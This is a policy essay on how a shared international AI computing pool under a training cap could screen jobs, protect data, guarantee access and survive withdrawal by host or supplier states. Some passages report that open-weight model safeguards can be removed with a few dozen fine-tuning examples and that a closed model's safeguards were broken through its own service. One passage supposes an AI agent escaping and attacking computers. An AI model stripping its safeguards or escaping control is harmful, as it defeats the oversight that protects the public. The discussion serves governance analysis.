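Someone must also audit the facility, because managers under pressure to keep the chips busy might approve jobs too easily. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting. An international facility has no obvious regulator to fine it, so its members would have to appoint outside auditors and agree on the consequences of a bad report.

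### Four requests

The four requests in the table are invented. The decisions assume the facility applies the rules Scher and colleagues proposed, and the running times use their 8-bit rate.

| Request | Compute | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an image model to recognise crop diseases | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP: 8 H100s for two hours | Accept after routine checks |
| Train a national-language model | 5 × 10²² FLOP: 64 H100s for nine days | Accept if inspectors approve the code and data |
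| Train a larger general-purpose model | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP: 1,000 H100s for 23 days | Refuse |
| Run an existing model to automate AI research | 10²⁵ operations: 5,000 H100s for 23 days | Refuse if the research is prohibited |

The crop-disease job uses less than 1% of the compute that triggers monitoring, so the agreement would not require a report. A reviewer would only need to know what data the team was using. Photographs of diseased leaves are harmless, but a specialist should look at a request to predict which mutations would help a fungus spread. An agricultural institute that the facility already knew could probably start within a day.

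The language model job would have to go through the full procedure for runs above 10²² FLOP. Its developers would have to say whether they were training a new model or adapting an old one. The job would use a twentieth of the compute that Scher and colleagues allow for training a new model, but half of what they allow for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

Scher and colleagues count tokenizers, the tools that split text into pieces for a model to process, among the methods used to create frontier models. A team that invented a better tokenizer for a language that existing ones handle badly might therefore need to have it added to the list of approved methods.

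The third request is for twice the permitted maximum, and a general-purpose model would be unlikely to qualify for the technical body's exceptions for safety or medical work. The applicant could halve the run, but it might do better to adapt an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose original training took twice the compute requested. Under the limits in *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human*, the same request would not need a licence.

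The job that automates AI research is the hardest to judge. It trains no model, so limits on training don't apply, and its 5,000 chips would run at only a twentieth of the speed limit Aguirre proposes for inference. But Scher and colleagues would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient AI chips. Their technical body would classify such work as either prohibited or controlled. States could not host prohibited research or supply chips for it, while controlled research could go ahead under monitoring. The facility could accept the job if the same model were searching for new drugs instead.

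If the applicant is honest about the purpose, the facility only has to ask the technical body for a decision. If the applicant is not, the usage records will be little help, because they would correctly show inference and might look much the same as those of a model answering patients' questions. To tell the difference, staff would have to read samples of users' questions and the model's answers. Many AI companies already monitor their users, for instance to find people trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive that monitoring is. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for a dangerous purpose.

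In August 2025 they thought this problem was manageable, because models at the time did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much. Models have improved since then, so the facility should have a rule for large inference jobs from the start. For example, it could require sampling for anyone using more than 100,000 chip-hours a month. A country running a medical assistant on 68 H100s would use about 50,000, so its patients' questions would stay private. The research job in the table would use 2.8 million and would be sampled.

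### Health records and defence data

A health ministry might want to train a model on patient records that it may not legally show to anyone else. It could keep the records hidden from the facility if the training used less than 10²² FLOP, which is probably enough for many specialised medical models. Egan and Heim note that some cloud companies offer "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for the company to look at a customer's data. The facility could use this and still count the hours of computing the ministry used.

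For jobs above 10²² FLOP, the technical body's staff would have to be able to examine the training data. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require their access to be supervised and logged, prevent copying, and forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices. These sensible protections are meant to cover health records, classified files and trade secrets. But another article of the draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. An inspector's report could reveal a good deal about a country's hospitals even if no patient record left the building. A treaty for a shared facility should let the body share only how much compute a job used and whether it passed the checks.

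Governments could also expand the checks later. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points out that they could require compute providers to access and disclose more than usage and transaction records. The treaty would need to state which data staff may open and for what purpose, so that no member could add data or purposes on its own.

Another way to protect patients is federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own records. But this requires computing power at the hospitals, which many of the countries concerned lack.

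Classified defence work does not belong in a shared facility. No government would let foreign staff examine its military data, and other members would distrust a sealed military job more than any other. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive national sites, but members sharing a building would have little reason to accept weaker inspections there. CERN's treaty avoids the problem by excluding military work.

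### Delays, refusals and appeals

Screening can be expensive, but delay would probably hurt the facility's users more. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but a single computing facility would spend very little by comparison. The language model in the table would take 28 hours to train on 500 H100s, but its developers might wait weeks for permission. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a government five days to answer a complaint about its compliance but sets no deadline for inspectors to approve a training run.

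The draft also lets either the American or the Chinese inspector withhold approval without giving a reason. Either government could block a rival's researchers and call it a safety decision, and the researchers could not prove otherwise. One protection would be to remove the applicant's name and country from the application after the identity check, before technical reviewers see it. This would work for the crop-disease model but hardly for a model of a national language, since the language would suggest the applicant's country.

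The facility could also publish how many applications it refuses from each country. Suppose it refused 4% overall, but 10 of the 50 applications from one country. If it treated all applicants alike, the chance of 10 or more refusals would be about one in 40,000. That would justify an investigation, although the country's researchers might work on more dangerous subjects. The figures would be weaker evidence of unequal treatment for countries that apply rarely, because a country with five applications would have an almost one in five chance of at least one refusal even if it were treated like the others.

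Under the draft, only a state can dispute a decision. A university would have to persuade its own government to complain to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would be judging their own inspectors. Ostrom's principles include a quicker, cheaper and more local way to settle disputes.

The facility could have new reviewers look at a refused application within ten working days, and an independent panel could hear any dispute that remains. The job would not run in the meantime, but the facility would reserve the hours so that the applicant's country did not lose them by waiting. States could still take a pattern of unfair refusals to an international court, as CERN's members can. The panel's members would need permission to see everything the reviewers saw, because the full reason for refusing a biology project may be too dangerous to send to the applicant.

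## Is guaranteed use of a frontier model worth more than guaranteed chips?

Chips in a shared facility let a country train and run its own models, once its jobs pass the screening. Many governments might prefer to use a model that a leading company has already trained, which would take fewer engineers and wouldn't require anyone to inspect training code. A treaty could guarantee either, and the better choice depends on how strict the cap is and what the country wants to do.

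### Resources, access or money

Dennis, Manning and colleagues wrote *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The report compares three things that leading AI countries and companies could share with everyone else: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

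The resources include compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Compute is attractive because the recipient can use it to train, adapt or run a model. Developers in poorer countries could build systems for languages and health problems that companies neglect. But compute is expensive and worth little without skilled people. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Dennis and colleagues also warn that wider access to compute could help malicious users, and that leading states may not want to give away a strategic advantage.

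Sharing access to finished systems spares the recipients the cost of development and brings the companies more users. Price is still an obstacle. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Subsidies or lower regional prices could help, although users in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount. If people use a model through an API, its owner can restrict what they do with it, which lowers the risk of misuse but leaves users dependent on the owner.

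Money is more flexible than chips or model access, because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. Companies could promise in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits, or governments could tax those profits and pay into a global fund. But companies have duties to their shareholders, and governments have a poor record on aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income.

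Dennis and colleagues expect a good system to combine several options. They would start with internet infrastructure and specialised applications for health or farming, which carry little risk. They also consider whether sharing schemes might be unnecessary, because when they wrote, most of the world could already download models close to the frontier. That argument is weaker now that companies have restricted some of their strongest models to selected users, and a global cap would weaken it further.

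### How a cap changes the comparison

Without a cap, a country with enough chips could in principle catch up with the leading companies. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, it could not legally repeat the training of the best existing models, however many chips were in the pool. Better training methods would narrow the gap only over several years, and restrictions on AI research would make this take longer.

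For tasks that need the most capable model available, such as checking a national payment system for security flaws, access to an existing model would be worth more than chips. A training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would make little difference to this for a modest pool, because the pool would have too few chips to reach that limit.

The cap would also protect the owners of existing models from new competitors. Dennis and colleagues note that continued price cuts may depend on a competitive market. If only a few companies had trained frontier models before the cap took effect, buying access at the market price could become expensive. A treaty should therefore fix a price or an amount of use. Higher profits for those companies would also make a share of the proceeds more valuable.

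Chips would still have several advantages. A university could adapt a model to a local language without asking a company's permission, and its students would learn how training works. They might also have more reason to stay in the country, though a few hours on a shared machine won't outweigh the higher salaries in California. A ministry could choose when to change models instead of having to switch when a provider retired one.

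The advantage for private data is less certain. If the pooled chips are abroad, patient records sent to them cross a border, just as they would if sent to a company's API. The ministry would need either technical protection for the records or chips in its own country.

### Who got the restricted models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company feared that criminals would use the model for attacks, and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

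Anthropic did not name the countries, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* lists 14, citing the Financial Times: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only one in the Global South. The list may be incomplete, and Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme much further.

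Anthropic gave access to particular organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Business Today reported that the expected users in India were the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services and the government's cyber emergency team. Canada's government got the model through its national cybersecurity centre. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* pointed out that this left Canada reliant on the will of an American company.

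Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 users on that basis is sensible, but it works against small countries. A power company in a country of five million could never qualify, even if an attack would black out the whole country. Such countries still benefit when a software supplier fixes a flaw in a product they use, and the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But they cannot use the model to find flaws in software that only they use.

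OpenAI chose a similar group of countries for its own cyber programmes. In May it added South Korea and Japan to a government scheme that already included the United States and Canada, according to DigitalToday. By June it also had partnerships with Australia, France, Germany and EU institutions, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to vetted members of its Daybreak security programme (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Ordinary customers were to get the model later, without its full cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI offered a newer specialised model through the same programme (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

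Companies and governments can block access to these models even when money is available. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. That is a third of what the UN hopes to raise for its AI fund, although OpenAI sets the prices of its own products. Applicants must still pass the company's checks, and those who pass can lose access if a government intervenes. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its promised access to Mythos in June after an American export order, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the US government then eased the order for some "trusted" American firms.

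### What would "cheap restricted API access" include?

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, would offer "cheap restricted API access" to non-member countries that kept to the plan's training limit. This access could be worth far more than chips, because an AGI could presumably write software and design local applications for a country with few engineers.

The draft treaty limits the offer to models that the project has chosen to make openly available. It sets no deadline for releasing them and doesn't specify which abilities the project may remove. The project could keep its promise by selling an old model, or a new one that refuses many requests.

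Two versions of a model can behave very differently. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models respond to advanced cyber requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for approved security researchers, completed 95%. The test mainly measures willingness to help, and a health ministry would rarely make such requests. But a national cyber agency with a right to "GPT-5.6" would care a great deal which version it received.

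A useful guarantee would name the model version, or promise the same one that the project's members use for civilian work. It should also limit how long the countries it covers must wait for a new model after members get it. The provider could still withhold dangerous abilities, provided the treaty listed them and approved agencies in every participating country could apply for access. OpenAI already checks users' identities, monitors what they do and makes them sign legal statements about their use. An international body could apply similar checks without limiting access to one company's preferred countries.

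### Running open-weight models on pooled chips

A country can also combine the two approaches by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on pooled chips. It would get a capable model without training one, and the model's provider could not take back the downloaded copy.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that adapting open models to local languages, laws, farming and health care provides most of the development value at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Stauffacher gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for services that need local knowledge more than exceptional reasoning. He cites Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published its training data and methods as well as its parameters. He also warns that donated hardware is useless without power, internet connections and engineers. A shared site would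 provide the power, but users would still need internet connections and engineers.

Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. This is an average, and the lag can be longer in particular fields. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

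Open-weight models now go out of date quickly, but new ones replace them. Under a strict cap, nobody could train larger models, so new open-weight models would have to catch up through better methods alone, and the gap might last for years. But a downloaded copy would also stop falling further behind, so a country that can live with a model four months behind the frontier today might be able to live with it for a long time.

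Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the most detailed case for this route. He cites research that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, and regions with GPUs in only 30. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries therefore can't train advanced models, but they can download one and adapt it. He argues that cheap APIs are no substitute, because national data would still pass through foreign companies and the country would not learn to fit the models to its own institutions.

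Gomes also thinks that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. If governments offer no supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can check what they do. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because the smugglers were evading limits on chips and the staff were ignoring their employers' rules. Neither case shows what would happen if governments restricted model downloads.

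The safety objection is that anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Gomes acknowledges this, and reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it could be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples. He replies that closed models have the same weakness if their owners let customers adapt them. Researchers compromised an OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's own service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, whereas OpenAI can close an account or fix its service.

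Limits on training compute would not catch this kind of tampering. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a 70-billion-parameter model on one pass through 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An H100 could do that in about 20 seconds at the 8-bit rate. This is roughly 1/500,000 of the compute at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring.

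The objection applies most strongly to publishing a dangerous new model, and much less to running an already public one in a shared facility, because someone who wants a version without safeguards can make it elsewhere. The facility could also make misuse easier to notice. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where auditors can see them, though not those who are determined to hide. He would also build controls into the chips, but acknowledges that older hardware would be a problem. Until such chips are common, the facility could test every adapted model before offering it to the public.

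### A health ministry's choice

Suppose a health ministry in a country of 50 million people wants an assistant that answers patients' and nurses' questions. It can claim either a year's use of 64 H100s in the pool or frontier model use of the same value. At the earlier estimate of $57,500 per chip over four years, including power and staff, 64 chips cost about $920,000 a year.

Dennis and colleagues give a price of $18 for sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in January 2025, and receiving a million back. If a typical question and its answer each take 1,000 tokens, one answer costs 1.8 cents. The chip estimate also uses 2025 prices. The table is based on the assumption that each H100 can produce 1,000 tokens a second when running a medium-sized open-weight model for many users at once. Actual speeds vary widely between models.

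| What the ministry gets for $920,000 | Answers a year |
|---|---|
| Frontier model at the January 2025 price | 51 million |
| Frontier model at five times that price | 10 million |
| Frontier model at a tenth of that price | 510 million |
| Open-weight model on 64 H100s, busy 5% of the time | 101 million |
| Open-weight model on 64 H100s, busy 30% of the time | 605 million |

At the January 2025 price, the frontier model could answer about one question a year for every person in the country. The chips would produce more answers if they were busy more than 2.5% of the time. But if the ministry expects ten million questions a year, either option has enough capacity, and the accuracy of the answers matters more than extra capacity.

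Either guarantee could be worth more, depending on the price of the newest models. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. But that estimate is for a fixed level of ability, and the best current model may cost much more. If the four-month lag is right, open-weight models overtook the January 2025 model long ago, so paying for a frontier model makes sense only if a newer one gives noticeably better answers.

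The ministry could test both models before choosing. Suppose the frontier model gives harmful advice in 2% of cases and the open-weight model in 3%. Over ten million questions, the frontier model would give 100,000 fewer harmful answers, which would easily justify choosing it. Doctors would need to check about 4,000 answers from each model to detect a difference that small reliably. The questions should be in the languages patients speak, because a model that does better in English may do worse in a local language.

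If language turned out to be the main problem, the ministry could use its chips to adapt the open-weight model. An adaptation as large as the national-language job described earlier would take about nine days, leaving the chips free to answer questions for the rest of the year. But the ministry would need engineers and approval for the training, and if it had neither, it could lose a year getting started. The frontier model could be working within weeks if the provider accepted the ministry and the law let the ministry send patients' questions abroad.

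For large routine jobs, chips are the better choice. Sorting 300 million old clinic notes would cost $5.4 million through the API if each note used as many tokens as a question and answer. The 64 chips could do it in about six months while busy only 30% of the time. An open-weight model would probably be good enough for most of the notes, and staff could send the difficult ones to the frontier model after removing patients' names.

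A treaty could let ministries combine model use and chip time by setting an exchange rate between them. On these figures, an hour on one H100 costs about $1.64, the same as 91 answers from the frontier model. A ministry could start with model use while it trained its engineers, then convert more of its allowance into chip time each year. The facility would have to update the rate as prices changed. It would also need a contract obliging at least one model's owner to supply the answers, because otherwise only the chips would be guaranteed.

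## Could a host or supplier state take the guarantee away?

Pooled chips need a building, electricity, software and, every few years, replacements. Different governments and companies control these, and any of them could withdraw what it provides after other countries have accepted a cap. The times in the table are rough estimates for a pool whose chips last four years and are evenly spread in age.

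| What the pool needs | Who could withhold it | How soon users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The building and its power supply | The host government | The same day |
| Money for electricity and staff | The paying members | When the current budget ran out |
| Software updates and spare parts | The chip maker or its government | Within months, as faults went unrepaired |
| Replacement chips | Governments that control chip exports | Half the pool would be gone after two years |
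| The next generation of chips | The same governments, or members unwilling to pay | After several years, as users fell behind |

An export ban would work more slowly than a power cut but would be harder to get around. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Such bans can also affect close allies. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos because of an American order.

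Export controls could also help enforce the cap, so the pool should not be exempt from all of them. If it were, a country that had broken the cap could use the pool to get chips. The treaty could instead exempt only chips the facility owned, and let a supplier stop deliveries only if inspectors reported that earlier chips were missing.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Governments have tried to solve a similar problem with nuclear fuel. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), proposed restricting enrichment to facilities under multinational control. The International Peace Institute (2010) quotes his condition that there be "an assurance that legitimate would-be users could get their supplies".

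The IAEA later set up a fuel bank to provide such an assurance without the restriction. According to the IAEA, the bank leaves its members free to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a country can apply for fuel and still build its own enrichment plant. Countries under a computing cap would have given up some of their alternatives, so a broken promise would harm them more.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times. Donors gave about $150 million. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, lists about $50 million each from the US government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and €24.4 million from the EU. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each, and Norway gave $5 million. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and in-kind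 help.

The bank is a last resort. To buy from it, a country must have lost the fuel supply to a nuclear power plant and be unable to get more commercially or from another government. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and its Board must not be considering any problem with inspections there. The country pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the bank, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

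The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed (IAEA, 2017). A computing facility could copy this so that a country in need would not have to win a vote. But hostile governments on the Board might still make a country ineligible by keeping a question about inspections open.

The plant's managers said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that nobody had requested any of the uranium since the bank opened in 2019, so the bank's promise is untested. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the fuel market may have worked well enough that nobody needed the bank.

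The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan also depends on large powers. Russia enriched the uranium in 28 of the bank's 60 cylinders, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). Kazakhstan is landlocked, and World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* mentions a separate transit agreement with Russia. Russia has its own reserve of 123 tonnes at Angarsk for countries cut off from fuel for political reasons, but a country in a dispute with Russia would probably not want to rely on that reserve.

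Even Kazakhstan wants its own uranium supply, and in November 2026 its president called for a national reserve to last more than 100 years. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the reserve would be for domestic use only and might include low-enriched uranium. Countries that could afford their own chips would probably be just as reluctant to rely on a shared pool alone.

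### What a host can promise

Kazakhstan's agreement to host the IAEA's uranium bank, printed in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), would be a good starting point for a computing treaty. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it, even by passing a new law. Kazakhstan's import and export bans don't apply to the bank's property. Kazakhstan provides the storage for one euro a year, and if services such as electricity run short, it must give the bank the same priority as its main government institutions.

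The last promise is easy for Kazakhstan to keep, because stored uranium needs hardly any electricity. A pool of 10,000 H100s, however, would need about 10 megawatts. In a long power shortage, the host would have to choose between supplying foreign researchers and supplying its own factories, and voters would expect it to choose the factories.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 and renews automatically every ten years unless one side gives a year's notice. Kazakhstan can therefore end it lawfully, and the IAEA would then pay to move the uranium, but Kazakhstan would pay if its own breach forced the move. A state hosting pooled chips should have to give enough notice for the facility to build a replacement site, and should pay for the move whenever it chooses to end the arrangement.

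If a host broke its promises, owning the chips would help only if the facility could move them out and run them elsewhere. Arbitration might also come too late. Kazakhstan's agreement sends disputes to three arbitrators, but the two sides can take six months to appoint the second and another six to agree on the third. That year's delay would barely affect uranium, but it would use up a quarter of the working life of chips that last four years. A computing treaty should therefore appoint the arbitrators in advance and let them order the host to restore power within days.

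### What a supplier can promise

In 2011 Britain proposed a model agreement under which a supplier's government would promise not to interrupt a contract for enriching uranium. Other EU countries, the United States and Russia supported the text, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The government would issue an export licence and promise not to revoke or suspend it unless its international obligations or published licensing standards required it to.

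The second exception weakens the promise, because a government wanting to stop exports could publish stricter standards. It could then also demand the return of uranium it had already supplied. Each agreement would last at most three years, and the parties would settle disputes by negotiation unless they agreed on another method.

A similar promise for chips would have to freeze the licensing standards in force on the day of signing and last at least as long as the members' commitment to the cap. It should also cover software updates and spare parts, and exclude any right to take chips back. The facility could keep existing chips running for a while without the supplier's help by storing copies of the software it needs, but it could not write every security fix.

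### Why CERN ended its cooperation with Russia and ITER did not

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, while ITER kept Russia as a member. Russia had been an observer at CERN, never a member, and its five-year cooperation agreement renewed automatically unless one side gave at least six months' notice, according to CERN (2023).

CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) recounts. The CERN Council announced in June 2022 that it intended to let its cooperation agreement with Russia end, confirmed this in December 2023, and ended the cooperation on 30 November 2024. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) put the number of affected scientists at about 500. The agreement therefore protected their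 work for 33 months after the invasion, and CERN ended it without breaking any of its terms.

CERN had a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end it, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which cites the outlet T-invariant. The cooperation continued because ending the agreement required a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes. A compute pool could protect users' access in the same way, by requiring a large majority to end it.

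Russia is one of ITER's seven full members. The ITER agreement has rules for withdrawing but none for expelling a member. The members must agree unanimously on how to divide the costs, so the others could not reassign Russia's share without its vote. They also depend on components that Russia agreed to make. Finding another manufacturer would have delayed a reactor that was already many years late, whereas CERN's collider was already running.

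Most countries using a computing pool would be in a weaker position than Russia was at ITER, because they would supply nothing the others needed to keep the pool running. They would therefore need to be full members, with access that doesn't expire and a short list of reasons for suspending it.

Members would still have to decide whether to suspend a country that started a war. Giving computing time to an aggressor would be hard to defend, especially if it might help its army. But a country without access would have less reason to obey the cap. Members could start by suspending its vote, much as CERN started by suspending Russia's observer status, and limit its computing time to verified civilian work.

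### Why uranium keeps and chips do not

The fuel bank can sit unused for decades and still supply reactors. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium today can use the same fuel in 30 years. An IAEA expert quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Assures Kazakh Public Uranium Bank Will Be Safe, Secure Facility* said the fuel could be stored very safely for a long time.

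Spare chips hardly wear out in a warehouse, but they soon become outdated, and their maker eventually stops updating the software. A pool of 10,000 H100s that loses 2,500 a year would need 5,000 spares to stay at full size through a two-year export ban. At $31,000 each, the spares would cost $155 million, about as much as donors gave for the whole fuel bank.

The facility could install its oldest spares first and buy new ones to replace them, so that none became too old to use. Each chip would then spend two years in storage. Because newer chips are so much cheaper for the same computing, holding a two-year stock could halve the computing the facility can buy. A six-month stock of 1,250 chips would be easier to justify.

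Members could also pay for replacement chips in advance. This would protect the pool from a later budget cut, but if the supplier's government banned exports, the supplier could not deliver the chips. The money should therefore stay in a trust until the chips arrive.

Stockpiling makes more sense under a strict cap. If the limit on each training run is low, old chips could still complete every permitted run, so the pool would need to replace only chips that broke. But the spares would count against the pool's share of an aggregate cap. They would also be useful to a government that seized them, so storing them in small lots away from the main sites would be safer.

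### Several sites and shared shutdown controls

Dividing the pool among several countries would reduce the risk of losing all of it at once. Suppose each host had a 10% chance of cutting off its site within ten years, independently of the others. With one site, users would have a 10% chance of losing everything. With four equal sites, they would have a 34% chance of losing at least one, but only a 5% chance of losing two or more and a 0.01% chance of losing all four. The average loss would be the same, but users could usually move urgent jobs to another site.

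Dividing the pool among several sites would make each site less useful to a host that seized it. A run ten times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would take 46 days on 2,500 H100s instead of 12 on the whole pool, which would give other governments more time to react. Dividing the pool would not help against an export ban, which could stop replacements for all the sites at once.

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would host half of the data centres. Forethought explains that the nine founders would share shutdown switches because the United States might try to take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. The switches could stop a host from using the machines alone, but they could not make it share them.

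The switches would be another way for countries that depend on the pool to lose access. If any one of the nine founders could use them alone, and each independently had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a cutoff that year would be 17%. If two founders had to act, the chance would be 1.3%.

Requiring several governments to agree before a site can be shut down is risky in an emergency, for instance if an AI agent escaped and began attacking other computers. A treaty could let the host or any founder stop a site for up to three days, but require a two-thirds majority to keep it closed longer. Users would get the lost hours back. Backup generators would protect users from a host that cut the power, but the emergency switch would have to turn off the generators too.

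Legal immunity needs a similar exception. Kazakhstan's safety inspectors and emergency crews may enter the uranium store without the IAEA's permission, but the plant must record each visit and report it as soon as possible. The same rule would let a host deal with a fire or a dangerous computing job without giving it a general right to enter.

Geofencing built into the chips, which restricts where they will work, could also help. Gomes lists it among the possible tools against sanctions evasion. If a host moved pooled chips to its own laboratory, they might stop working. But whoever could change the permitted locations could also disable the whole pool, so members should share that power and not leave it to the chip maker's government.

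### What to do if access fails anyway

The British proposal was part of a three-level framework. Countries would first buy fuel on the market, then turn to government-supported backup suppliers, and use a physical reserve only if both failed. In a computing treaty, members with large data centres could be the backup suppliers. A 10,000-chip pool is such a small part of the world's computing capacity that they could replace all of its computing time for a few months while giving up little of their own. The treaty should specify in advance which members would do this and how many hours each owes.

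A stronger remedy would release a country from the cap if it lost its promised access. Members that wanted to preserve the cap would then have a good reason to keep the pool running. But a released country could invite foreign companies to train models there that exceed the cap, even if it had few chips of its own, so the failure of one data centre might cause the whole cap to fail.

A safer version would keep the limit on training runs and lift only the country's limit on owning chips, up to the number it had lost. If 100 states shared the pool equally, each could have 100 H100s in a monitored building at home. At the 8-bit rate, these could complete a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, but would need more than three years for one ten times as large. But if an export ban had caused the failure, the country might not be able to buy the chips, and would still need computing time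 from other members.

Only countries that have kept their own promises should qualify for release from the quota. Otherwise a government that wanted more chips could block the pool's budget, wait for the computing time to stop and then claim its release.

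## Would a shared facility meet Global South demands or prolong dependence?

In several declarations and strategies since 2024, developing countries have asked for access to AI, ownership of it, skills, finance and a say in the rules. A pooled facility would meet some of these demands much better than others, and a lot would depend on where it located its chips and whom it hired.

### What governments have asked for

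The most detailed list of demands comes from BRICS, a group of 11 countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders declared that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They asked for easier access to AI technology and its critical components, fewer barriers to research finance, and help with skills, especially for low- and middle-income countries. They also favoured open models that need few resources. They said each country should be free to write its own AI rules, and that international governance should centre on the United Nations.

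Meeting in New Delhi in September 2026, the leaders promised to carry out that statement and to work towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) also reproduces their commitment to a larger role for developing countries in global decisions. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that the Global South must go from "rule-taker" to "rule-shaper", allAfrica's *BRICS Summit Backs Stronger Global South Voice* (2026) reported. In February, two people who work on India's national AI programme had called for developing countries to stop being "AI takers" and become "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*.

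The 55-member African Union released a non-binding continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes its aims as using AI for development, building infrastructure and skills, managing the risks, and cooperating with industry and other regions. Its drafters also worried about electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies, so African governments may not welcome every offer to host a site.

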